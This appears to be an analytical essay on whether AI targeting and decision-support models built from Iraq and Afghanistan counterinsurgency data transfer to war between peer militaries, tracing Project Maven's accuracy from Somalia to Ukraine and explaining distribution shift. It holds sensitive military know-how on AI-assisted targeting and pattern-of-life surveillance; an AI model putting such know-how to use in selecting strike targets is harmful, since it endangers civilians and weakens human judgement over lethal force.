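# Counterinsurgency data from Iraq and Afghanistan and its use in war between peer militaries

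## What the Iraq and Afghanistan data recorded, and why critics say it will mislead

Counterinsurgency is military and political action against an armed group that fights a government from among the population. The United States and its allies fought such wars in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and in Iraq from 2003, against the Taliban, al-Qaeda in Iraq and later the Islamic State (ISIS). Their planners now worry more about a peer adversary, a state whose forces are comparable to their own and can contest the air, the electromagnetic spectrum and space. China and Russia are the usual examples. War with either would probably be a high-intensity conflict, which US doctrine calls "large-scale combat operations", with large regular forces, heavy losses and many engagements a day.

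The counterinsurgency wars produced an enormous amount of data, and the US military has used some of it to build and tune software. This software includes targeting models, which detect, identify or rank things a force might attack, and decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data to inform decisions that people still make. The best-known decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which displays machine detections alongside other intelligence. US combatant commands around the world have adopted such systems, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Critics argue that software built or tuned with this data will mislead commanders in a war between peer militaries. Others, including a former head of US special operations, think much of it will carry over.

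### The records

Drones recorded especially large volumes of data. Shultz and Clarke (2020), writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cite an estimate that US drones sent back 327,000 hours of video in 2011. The 2017 figure for US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was about 700,000 hours, or eighty years of viewing. Analysts did not watch all of it. When Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, asked in Baghdad in 2016 who was analysing the video from the tactical drones, he was told that no one was.

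That gap led to Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Its engineers found the footage scattered across systems that could not exchange files. They bought large hard drives, mailed them to units in the field and asked for each unit's richest data sets. At any moment, fifty or more drives were in transit. Handlers then copied, curated and labelled the contents by hand. Because the engineers asked for the richest footage rather than a random sample, the training data was unrepresentative even of the wars it came from, apart from any differences between those wars and one with China.

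Units also filed incident reports on bombings, firefights and weapons finds, recording the time, location and casualty count of each. These went into databases, the best known of which is the Combined Information Data Network Exchange (CIDNE). WikiLeaks published roughly 392,000 of the Iraq reports in 2010. Social scientists combined such reports with maps, surveys and data on aid spending, and Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro drew on this work in their 2018 book *Small Wars, Big Data*. According to *Military AI* (The Diplomat, 2020), they argued that data analysis greatly helps the stronger side in an asymmetric war, because information such as civilian tips so often determines the result. Their argument covers only asymmetric wars, so it doesn't show that data analysis would help as much in a war between peers.

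The captured phones, hard drives and documents came from raids. Task Force 714, the special operations force that hunted al-Qaeda in Iraq, carried out eighteen raids in August 2004 and three hundred in August 2006. Shultz and Clarke describe the cycle behind the increase, which the military calls F3EAD (find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate). Operators seized a suspect and his papers. Analysts searched the papers within hours and used the results to find the next house to raid, and each raid added material to the archive. An army that cannot raid an enemy headquarters and take its computers cannot collect data this way.

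Medical registries, chiefly the US military's trauma registry, recorded wounds, treatment and survival. Helicopters usually got the patients to a surgeon quickly, and did not have to cross a modern air defence network to do it. The survival rates therefore reflect the evacuation system as well as how the human body responds to wounds and treatment.

### The argument in steps

The critics' case appears in many versions. Written out, it runs as follows:

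1. The enemy in Iraq and Afghanistan fought in small groups, with no air force.
2. Allied aircraft flew almost unopposed.
3. Communications worked, including satellite links and GPS.
4. Analysts could watch a target for weeks before anyone acted.
5. A peer war changes all of these conditions.
6. Models fitted to the old records therefore lose accuracy in a peer war, and their users may not notice.

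*Political Violence in Post-9/11 Wars* lists the inequality of combat power as the most obvious way in which the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were unusual. It is a digest of Mikulaschek and Shapiro's article *Lessons on Political Violence from America's Post–9/11 Wars*, which reviews the research on both conflicts and discusses how far the findings apply to other wars.

Communications in Iraq and Afghanistan worked but were slow, by the account of Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He recalled commanders making decisions from slides that staff had built the day before, and small units going into danger without current intelligence. Breaking Defense reported his view that US forces could usually survive this against the Iraqi army or the Taliban but would not survive it against a modern opponent. The weaker claim that US forces could usually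 get by with slow communications in those wars is probably more accurate than the claim that communications were smooth.

Most of the dispute is about whether changed conditions make a model less accurate. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings "meaningfully different from their training data". The Modern War Institute (2026) makes a similar point in a paper on autonomy, which says that algorithms identify patterns reliably only where operations match the training environment. The word "meaningfully" is important because most of the many differences between two wars are irrelevant to a program that draws boxes around trucks.

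A model used in a new war could still recognise broad categories of equipment but fail to tell specific types apart, so how much this matters depends partly on how fine the distinctions have to be. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, points out that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, thinks the agencies use too little computer vision. Yet she accepts that models trained on static data sets risk going out of date quickly, because adversaries modify their equipment and practise deception.

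Models can also fail against insurgents. CEPA's *AI Would Have Failed to Protect Mosul* argues that poor data and poor logic would have caused any algorithm to fail when ISIS captured Iraq's second city in 2014. It also argues that AI does better in familiar situations than in novel ones. The insurgents changed how they fought, even though the government's forces had been collecting data on them for years.

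### Distribution shift

Machine learning has a general name for the problem. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use; *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) traces the definition to work by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues in 2008. Write *x* for the input, say an image, and *y* for what the model should predict from it, say "hostile vehicle". The old war supplied pairs (*x*, *y*) with some joint distribution p_old(*x*, *y*), and the new war supplies pairs with p_new(*x*, *y*). There is a shift whenever

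p_old(*x*, *y*) ≠ p_new(*x*, *y*).

Because p(*x*, *y*) = p(*y*|*x*) p(*x*) = p(*x*|*y*) p(*y*), the joint distribution can change in several ways, some harder to repair than others.

**The inputs change: p(*x*).** The same picture would still mean the same thing, but different pictures arrive. This is *covariate shift*. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes a targeting system that learned from sensors at one vantage point and performed badly on data from another. A peer war could easily force such a change, since a drone that circled over an Afghan village would have to look at a defended area from far off and at a slant, or leave the job to a satellite. Where the old data contain at least some examples of the new kind, engineers can give those examples more influence in training, with the weight

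w(*x*) = p_new(*x*) / p_old(*x*).

**The frequency of outcomes, p(*y*), changes.** This is called *label shift*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector marks 90% of hostile vehicles and wrongly marks 5% of civilian ones. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, about 15% of its alerts are correct. On a road where half are hostile, about 95% of the same detector's alerts are correct. A commander who learned on the first road to ignore most alerts will ignore too many on the second, and software with an alarm threshold set for the first road will filter out too many.

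A system suited to frequent threats can make the opposite error and treat friendly aircraft as hostile. In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) recall in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the batteries worked in a largely automatic mode and that crews had learned to trust the output. That mode suited heavy missile attack, but most of what flew over Iraq that spring was friendly. Patriot's software followed rules and did not learn from data, but a larger share of its alarms would still be false when threats were rare. If each class of object still looks as it did before, a system's odds that an object is hostile can be corrected by multiplying them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones, but this requires knowing the new frequencies, which nobody does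 in the first weeks of a war.

**The relationship between input and outcome, p(*y*|*x*), changes.** This is often called *concept shift*, and reweighting old records cannot fix it. Peace Science Digest's *Political Violence in Post-9/11 Wars* reports as a main research finding that areas of Iraq with mobile phone coverage saw less violence, because civilians could phone in tips about insurgents. A forecasting model could reasonably treat coverage as a sign of safety. Between armies that search for each other's emissions, a phone that is switched on can reveal its user's position. Russia's defence ministry blamed its own soldiers' phones for the Ukrainian strike on their quarters in Makiivka on New Year's Day 2023, which it said killed 89 of them. One strike does not overturn a statistical result about districts, but it shows how the relationship could reverse. Detecting a reversal would require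 new examples with known outcomes.

**The new war contains things that are absent from the old data.** The Taliban had no radar-guided missile brigades, jamming regiments or inflatable tanks. For such cases, p_old(*x*) = 0 while p_new(*x*) > 0, so calculating the weight w(*x*) would require dividing by zero, and reweighting the old data cannot help. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can only choose from that list, so it may label a mobile launcher "truck", possibly with high confidence. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes such failures as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate, meaning that they will happen but no one can say beforehand which object will cause them.

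In practice, these changes happen together. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, uses the term "general distribution shift" when both inputs and labels change, and war with China would surely be an example. Distinguishing the types is still useful because each needs a different fix. An engineer who mistakes a change in meaning for a change in inputs will retrain on the wrong data.

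A model's failure in new conditions may go unnoticed, partly because of how developers test. If they hold back part of the old footage and score the model on that, the score stays high however much conditions have changed. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), written for US defence evaluators, warns that a test set with too little variety makes the measured error differ from the true error in an unknown direction. Evaluators therefore cannot add a safety margin with any confidence.

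The other reason is that militaries seldom find out whether a model's predictions in war were right. A retailer whose software predicts a purchase knows by the evening whether the customer bought, but a military that strikes a misidentified building may never learn of the mistake. Kane and Chaudhry write that no one, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct during the 2026 campaign against Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that a military that does not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot say whether its tools make things better or worse. Accuracy could therefore have fallen during the Iran campaign without anyone noticing, though this evidence does not show that it did.

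### Lindsay's argument about stable conditions

The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a deeper reason for doubt, which does not depend on any particular data set. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue from economics that as machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, the things people use along with it become more valuable, namely good data and clear judgment about goals. Businesses can often supply both, but armies at war may have neither, or not to the same degree. An army that relies more on AI will therefore depend more on its people.

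The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* contrasts the institutionalised environments and common standards of commerce with the more anarchic and unpredictable environment of military systems. A bank's loan model works because courts enforce contracts, forms have the same fields every year and most borrowers are not trying to harm the bank. Lindsay told Georgia Tech that the conditions that make AI work in commerce are the hardest to meet in a military environment. An enemy also has every reason to undermine those conditions. Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military* notes that data about adversary systems and behaviour are the hardest to collect and need careful sorting to avoid deception.

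This criticism goes further than distribution shift. It implies that data from the new war would be poor too, so replacing the old records would not be enough.

The two arguments do not fit together easily, however. Iraq was a war too, and a confusing one. If war itself removes the conditions AI needs, the counterinsurgency records should never have supported useful models, and there would be little accuracy to lose. The most likely explanation is that American dominance kept conditions in Iraq and Afghanistan unusually stable for a war. The same drones flew the same orbits from the same bases for years, and no enemy could reach the data centres. On that reading, a peer war would remove this stability.

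In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines may replace people where the problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful. Maintenance is a reasonable candidate. US Special Operations Command tried software that predicts faults in its aviation regiment's helicopters, and Shultz and Clarke report that the results were strong enough for the command to extend it across its fleets. Salt air and harder flying would change how gearboxes wear, but gearboxes do not adapt to the model's predictions as an enemy could.

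### The case for transfer

Clarke commanded US Special Operations Command when he and Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, made their case in 2020. They had watched a force that was losing to al-Qaeda in Iraq rebuild itself around data, and they thought the lesson applied beyond al-Qaeda. The force had more information than its analysts could read, so it merged its databases, put analysts beside operators and used each find to guide the next search. Any army with modern sensors has the same problem. Clarke said in a webcast that the same targeting approach, sped up by AI, could serve the whole military. Breaking Defense's *AI In The Grey Zone* reported that the Maven team and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were already extending the team's work to the "peer competitor fight".

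Their account of Maven's first deployments supports this. Only about half of the early algorithms' detections were accurate, but the programme survived because engineers went to the units, listened to blunt complaints and changed the software. Such an experience leaves a force with data pipelines, people who know how to use them, and a habit of fixing software that performs badly. All of these could still be useful even if the algorithms did poorly in the first week of a new war.

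Conflict between peer militaries also involves much that resembles counterinsurgency. Russia and China use proxies and propaganda to get what they want without provoking an American armed response. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute gave the example of the South China Sea, where Chinese maritime militia vessels can pass for fishing boats among coast guard, navy and civilian ships. To tell them apart, analysts have to learn each vessel's pattern of life, meaning its usual movements and habits, as they did with suspects in Iraq. In an open war, armies would still have to move through very large cities full of civilians.

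Tripodi and Wiger, also writing for the Modern War Institute, report that 127 of the 152 conflicts between 1945 and 1999 that killed more than a thousand people were civil wars. They expect war between near-peers to include all the irregular activity that some officers hoped they had left behind. Planners are tempted to ignore that activity. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare* describes a wargame of an invasion in the Indo-Pacific whose organisers removed the civilian population so that American and Chinese tanks could fight undisturbed, but complications arose anyway.

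The methods used in the manhunts in Iraq have since worked against the head of a state with a large army. On 28 February 2026 an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the basis of US intelligence, according to Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026). The Irish Times (2026) reported that Israel had controlled nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years, and that analysts had watched the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials arriving for work. Citing the Financial Times, Berman writes in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* that algorithms helped turn these observations into pattern-of-life models of the guards. The Defense Post adds that analysts used social network analysis to map relationships and identify who made decisions.

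The strike shows that the methods work against a state when the old conditions hold, but not that they work without those conditions. Iran could not contest its own airspace on equal terms, and the surveillance took place over years, largely in peacetime, through cameras that the Iranians had installed themselves. The target also adapted. By August Khamenei's son and successor had reportedly used no phone or computer for over 150 days, and ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026) describes Israeli and American intelligence relying on spies and leakers to find out whether he was alive. Russia, which is much closer to a peer, shut down the system protecting Vladimir Putin after seeing how AI had aided the campaign, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). Osama bin Laden also gave up phones, but a state can impose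 such precautions on far more people.

Tripodi and Wiger also support the engineers' case less than they first appear to. They want officers to study counterinsurgency because it teaches uncertainty, and they deny that it offers any reliable formula for influence and control. A reader can accept both points and still oppose reusing a model. The number of civil wars also doesn't show how accurate a model would be in a war between peer militaries. The US Army has misjudged in both directions how well lessons carry over from one war to another. After Vietnam it discarded what it knew about insurgency, and in the 2000s, according to War Room, advocates of counterinsurgency applied lessons from Malaya and Vietnam to Iraq as proof that there was a "right way" to do it.

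### What would settle it

Clarke and Shultz mostly defend methods, namely collecting data widely, merging it, searching it quickly and retraining models. The critics mostly attack fitted models, meaning the specific parameters that software learned from particular footage. Part of the disagreement therefore disappears, because a military could keep the methods and discard the fitted models.

What remains is a question about measurement, and the two sides should expect different results.

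| Comparison | If the critics are right | If transfer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The old model, unchanged, on labelled data from the old war and the new one | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls a little |
| Human analysts on the same material | They lose much less than the model | They lose about as much |
| The old model plus some new data, against a model built from new data alone | The old data give no head start | The old data save time and labelling |
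| Time to retrain, against time for the enemy to change | The enemy is usually faster | The engineers usually keep up |

Comparing models with human analysts matters because footage from a peer war may be harder for both to interpret, shot from farther away and degraded by smoke and jamming. If a model's score and the analysts' score both drop twenty points, the task is harder, and the model's training on counterinsurgency data may not have caused its drop. Testers would also have to report results separately for each task, since a good score on identifying trucks would be little evidence that a model can forecast what an enemy commander will do.

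Such tests are feasible for image recognition. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* notes that operators can in principle verify a vehicle classifier's output and retrain the model if it is faulty, which is much harder with the language models that now help to write plans. The obstacle is that hardly any labelled data from a peer war exist before one starts. The Carnegie Endowment expects such a war to remove many barriers to military AI, but warns that by then it may be too late for the changes that matter.

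## Project Maven's image recognition, from Somalia to Ukraine

Project Maven comes closest to providing such a test. The US military used Maven's detectors in Somalia, then in Afghanistan and the Philippines, and in 2022 began using them to detect Russian forces in Ukraine. Conditions changed with each move, and a few accuracy figures from these deployments have become public.

Nearly all of those figures come from one reporter, Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book *Project Maven* draws on hundreds of interviews with people who built, used or opposed the system. Outsiders have few other sources, since the budget is secret and reporters have been unable to use freedom-of-information requests for years. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book for Lawfare in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, calls it even-handed but adds that leaders of military projects usually try to control what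 gets out, so Manson may sometimes have heard a curated version.

### How a detector works

A detector takes in a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label. To prepare its training data, human labellers go through frames of drone video, draw a rectangle around every object of interest and choose a label such as "person", "vehicle" or "building" from a fixed list. During training, the detector produces its own boxes for the same frames. A program measures how far these are from the human ones, in position and in label, and slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the detector can draw boxes on frames that nobody has labelled.

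Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), another review of Manson's book. Maven had trouble getting accurate labels. Manson told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of the project, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Bad labels harm both training and testing, because the network learns the mistakes and testers then grade it against more mislabelled images.

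The network gives each box a score between 0 and 1, a rough measure of confidence. Software displays only the boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reveals more of the real objects but also produces more false detections. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the displayed boxes appear in yellow in the Maven Smart System, where a person can confirm or reject the label.

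To grade a detector, testers compare its boxes with a human's. They usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the human's box enough, often by at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Two numbers then matter:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

A detector that correctly marks one truck in a city and misses all the others has perfect precision but very low recall. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is of little use here because every empty patch of desert left unmarked would count as a correct judgement. Yet officials and reporters mostly use the word "accuracy" when they discuss Maven, and they seldom say whether they mean precision or recall.

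Maven's early algorithms treated each frame of video as a separate still, so the box marking an object could vanish in one frame and come back in the next. Suppose the software finds a man in 70% of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second. His box is then missing from about nine frames every second. The flicker is maddening to watch, but an analyst who looked for one second would almost certainly see the box at some point. This may help explain why operators found the software unusable but sometimes better than their own eyes.

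### Somalia and Afghanistan

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved Project Maven in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, chose to start with special operations forces in Somalia. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), a podcast interview for Tech Policy Press, that he chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. Someone on the team also knew a commander there.

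Maven's algorithms performed poorly at first, labelling clouds as flying school buses. They put flickering boxes on everything, and the software barely worked with the older systems on the base. The operators disconnected it, and Kraus quotes Manson's remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". Maven then sent someone who knew the work of drone analysts to sit among them and help. They tried different displays, because a solid blob over a man's shoulder could hide a weapon, while a box around him would not. Eventually, during a live raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, and some of the sceptics began to change their minds. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

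These errors are a poor example of distribution shift. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia itself. The software was therefore failing on roughly the terrain it was trained on. Its precision of below 50% was close to the baseline for measuring how much accuracy it lost elsewhere.

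The models were less accurate elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's version of Shabibi's analysis, cites a figure from Manson's book that puts the first generation's detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

By 2018 the military was using Maven at more than sixty sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, where the software labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. According to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), a book excerpt, Cukor argued that putting AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and to teach soldiers how far to trust it. His argument has some merit, because engineers learned from operators' complaints which mistakes mattered, and a laboratory test would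 probably not have revealed the problem with the blob. But much of the risk fell on the people under the drones, whom nobody had consulted.

The software improved, and its supporters often describe a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software marked him in less than a second. Speed of that kind could save lives, but the case is weak evidence because the team picked the video after a human had been slow on it. A fair comparison would also include videos in which the analyst was quick and the software marked a tree by mistake.

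### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi asked whether Maven's arrival in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, as its advocates had said AI would. She used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there, which go back to 2007, to compare the two years on either side of December 2017, when Manson says the software arrived. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, and the last row of the table is calculated from them by division.

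| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Had the later strikes killed civilians at the earlier rate, about 60 people would have died, so deadlier strikes account for 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that hurt civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers that small, a gap of this size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

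US policy in Somalia also changed in 2017. In March, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* cites figures confirmed by the Pentagon showing that the yearly number of strikes about tripled after Trump took office, eleven months before Maven arrived. About nine of the 24 months in the "before" column fall under the new rules, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the new rules from those of Maven. The operators also had the software switched off for some time after December 2017.

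The counts of civilian deaths could be too high or too low. Airwars grades each report of civilian harm, and its archived tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists at least 91 civilian deaths from incidents with two or more credible sources or a US admission, and at least 89 more from incidents with a single source. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, objects that some single-source reports mention only "international partners" and never directly accuse the United States. Official figures are not much more reliable. After a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command said it had killed five terrorists and assessed that no civilians had died. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child, and called this its first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia.

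Shabibi's text is more careful than its headline. Shabibi notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so AI's role in civilian harm is close to impossible to establish, and claims only that there is no evidence of a reduction. The figures support that claim, but they are also compatible with Maven having contributed to the rise, since it was meant partly to find more targets faster, and more strikes mean more chances to kill the wrong people. To find out whether it did contribute, someone would need to know which strikes relied on a detection and compare them with strikes under the same rules that did not.

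None of this bears much on transfer to another war, since the developers had trained those models on footage from Somalia. A 2019 case from Syria is more useful, because it shows how little a commander may learn from a correct detection. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven flagged a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, later told NPR that he and two friends killed in the attack were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly but people wrongly judged its occupants to be hostile, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented that mistake.

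### The Philippines

By the time Maven reached the Philippines, some of its models succeeded about 70% of the time in Afghanistan, but only 30% of the time in the Philippines. The Economist's review attributes the difference to the background, since people now walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too, that the success rate was 30% "or lower", and that the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything".

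This is the cleanest comparison in Maven's history, but critics of counterinsurgency data could easily misuse it. The models' success rate fell by more than half in the Philippines, mostly because the landscape was different. The conditions that critics associate with a peer war did not change. The armed groups there had no air force, radar-guided missiles or effective jammers, and drones could circle as they had over Afghanistan.

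The models failed on a move from one counterinsurgency to another, so they were evidently more fragile than the critics' argument requires. But this also means that a bad score against China would not show that counterinsurgency data was to blame, because the problem might be that the data came from a desert. A model trained on footage of Chinese armour on exercise in the Gobi could fail in Taiwan's hills for the same reason that models trained on Afghan footage failed in the jungle. The Gobi footage might turn out to be no more useful than footage of a different enemy in terrain like Taiwan's.

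Even the size of the drop depends on what "success" meant. If the 70% was precision, part of the fall could have come from there being fewer people to find. Write *n* for the number of real objects per square kilometre, *r* for recall and *f* for the number of false detections per square kilometre. Then

precision / (1 − precision) = *rn* / *f*.

The left side is 2.33 at 70% and 0.43 at 30%. The same detector, making mistakes at the same rate, would therefore fall from 70% to 30% in an area with 5.4 times fewer people per square kilometre. This explanation fails if the 70% was recall, because recall doesn't depend on how common the objects are. Manson's statement that the models could not recognise anything sounds like a loss of recall, so the jungle probably did make the detector miss more objects. How much of the 40-point drop this accounts for is unknown.

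### The 18th Airborne Corps and the turn to satellites

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which keeps troops ready to deploy anywhere at short notice, began testing whether the Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for CSET, describes the series of exercises the corps ran, called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers found possible targets, worked out which they could lawfully attack, ranked them, assigned them to firing units and, in the later stages, fired live rounds at practice targets. Developers sat in on the exercises and worked in 90-day cycles, each timed to an exercise, so that a bad change to the software showed up within weeks.

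Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This compares efficiency in an exercise with efficiency in a war. It shows that the software removed a great deal of telephoning and retyping, but not how well the detectors worked.

Soldiers told Probasco's team about an algorithm that did worse as the weather changed. The soldiers had noticed the problem and told the developers, who improved the algorithm across different kinds of weather. This was a small distribution shift, and it was handled as defenders of transfer say such shifts should be. But the algorithm kept working in the meantime, so the episode is little guide to what happens when a shift breaks a model outright.

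Around the same time, Maven began training models on satellite images. This was sensible preparation for a peer war because, as Kraus notes, satellites are harder than drones to shoot down or jam. The funding stream that became Project Maven had originally paid for AI for satellite imagery, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026).

The change from drone video to satellite images makes Maven's later record harder to treat as a test of counterinsurgency data. A drone over a village records continuous video, often at an angle and close enough to show a man's arms. A satellite takes a still image from overhead. The hull of a T-72, a common Russian tank, is about seven metres long and three and a half wide, so it covers about 23 pixels by 12 in a commercial image with 30-centimetre pixels. Engineers can reuse some of what a network learned from drone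 video, such as how to find edges and corners, but they need new labelled images for the rest. So by 2022 the Pentagon had stopped relying on its old video for part of the job, before any peer enemy forced it to.

### Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Wiesbaden, Germany, and used the Maven Smart System to look for Russian forces. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article drawing on the New York Times and Bloomberg, describes the invasion as the first chance to try Maven in a conventional ground war between two armies. The corps commander, Christopher Donahue, told the Times that Ukraine "became our laboratory".

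The algorithms failed almost at once. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise tanks, or much of anything in snow. They were also useless for assessing battle damage because they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. An analyst who mistakes a wreck for a working tank may waste a rocket on it.

Only some of these failures had to do with fighting a peer. Snow would have caused problems for the same models in a war against insurgents in a cold country. Tanks matter more to the critics' case because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan mostly did not have them, so years of footage from those wars held few examples. Tanks without turrets are a product of high-intensity conflict, in which two armies destroy large numbers of each other's tanks. None of the listed failures came from Russian attempts to fool the software.

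The repair began by luck, when a long line of Russian vehicles stalled on the way to Kyiv. This gave the Americans many tanks to photograph in one place, in the right weather, all clearly Russian. They bought and tasked more satellite pictures, sent them to the United States and had contractors including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services retrain the models. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that this retraining happened overnight. According to her interview with The Wire China, getting the scores back up "took time". Both can be true, because one training run may take a night while collecting pictures, labelling them and repeating the training may take weeks. According to Kraus, the corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians by May, about three months into the war.

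In 2021 and 2022 the Maven team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If a team tests that many models on the same images and keeps the best, some will have scored well because they happened to suit those images, and they will usually do worse on new ones.

The Americans called the locations "points of interest", to avoid implying that they were choosing targets and had thereby joined the war. Each came with an elevation, a time stamp and slightly imprecise coordinates. The corps passed along 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day in 2022. Cloud computing for the software cost about $1 million a month. After the United States supplied HIMARS launchers, whose GPS-guided rockets could hit targets far behind the front, the Ukrainians could act on many more of the points. David's *Command & Deploy*, a review in the Literary Review, credits the combination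 of rockets and Maven with part of Ukraine's success that summer.

The record is impressive, and the Americans and Ukrainians clearly found the system worth using. But the figure of 267 counts the points a targeting cell sent out after people had checked them, and no one has published how many were correctly identified. Nor can anyone separate the detector's contribution from that of the analysts, the intercepted signals and the rockets.

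### What the percentages can support

Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced about ten false detections per square kilometre it assessed. This may be the most informative number in the public record, because its meaning is fairly clear. An analyst who ran the software over 1,000 square kilometres would get about 10,000 false detections.

How bad that is depends on where the analyst looks. Suppose a detector finds 60% of vehicles and makes ten false detections per square kilometre. If a stalled column puts 50 vehicles in one square kilometre, the detector finds 30 of them, and 75% of its detections are right. In open country with one vehicle per square kilometre, only about 6% are right. The densities are invented, but they show how a unit that first used the software on the column near Kyiv could have come to overrate it.

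Bloomberg's figures from early 2024, which York repeats, came from Manson's reporting. Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%, and only 30% in snow. The military has since replaced those models, so the figures are weak evidence of what Maven can do now, but they are the only public comparison between the software and people.

Testers probably arrived at the 60% by showing the soldiers and the software a set of images containing tanks and counting how often each got the answer right. Such a test would not measure how often the software sees a tank in an empty field. The figure is unlikely to be precision across open ground. With ten false detections per square kilometre, a precision of 60% would need 15 correct ones in the same area, and few parts of the front can have held that many tanks.

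There is also no figure for soldiers in snow to compare with their 84%, so nobody can tell how much of Maven's drop came from the model and how much from the difficulty of seeing tanks in snow. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, in part because it had no human baseline. The team also thought the comparison unfair, since software can search an area too large for any human team and leave people to check what it finds. That is a reasonable defence of a screening tool only if people do check, and one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The corps had meanwhile cut the steps in its targeting cycle that needed a human from six to two.

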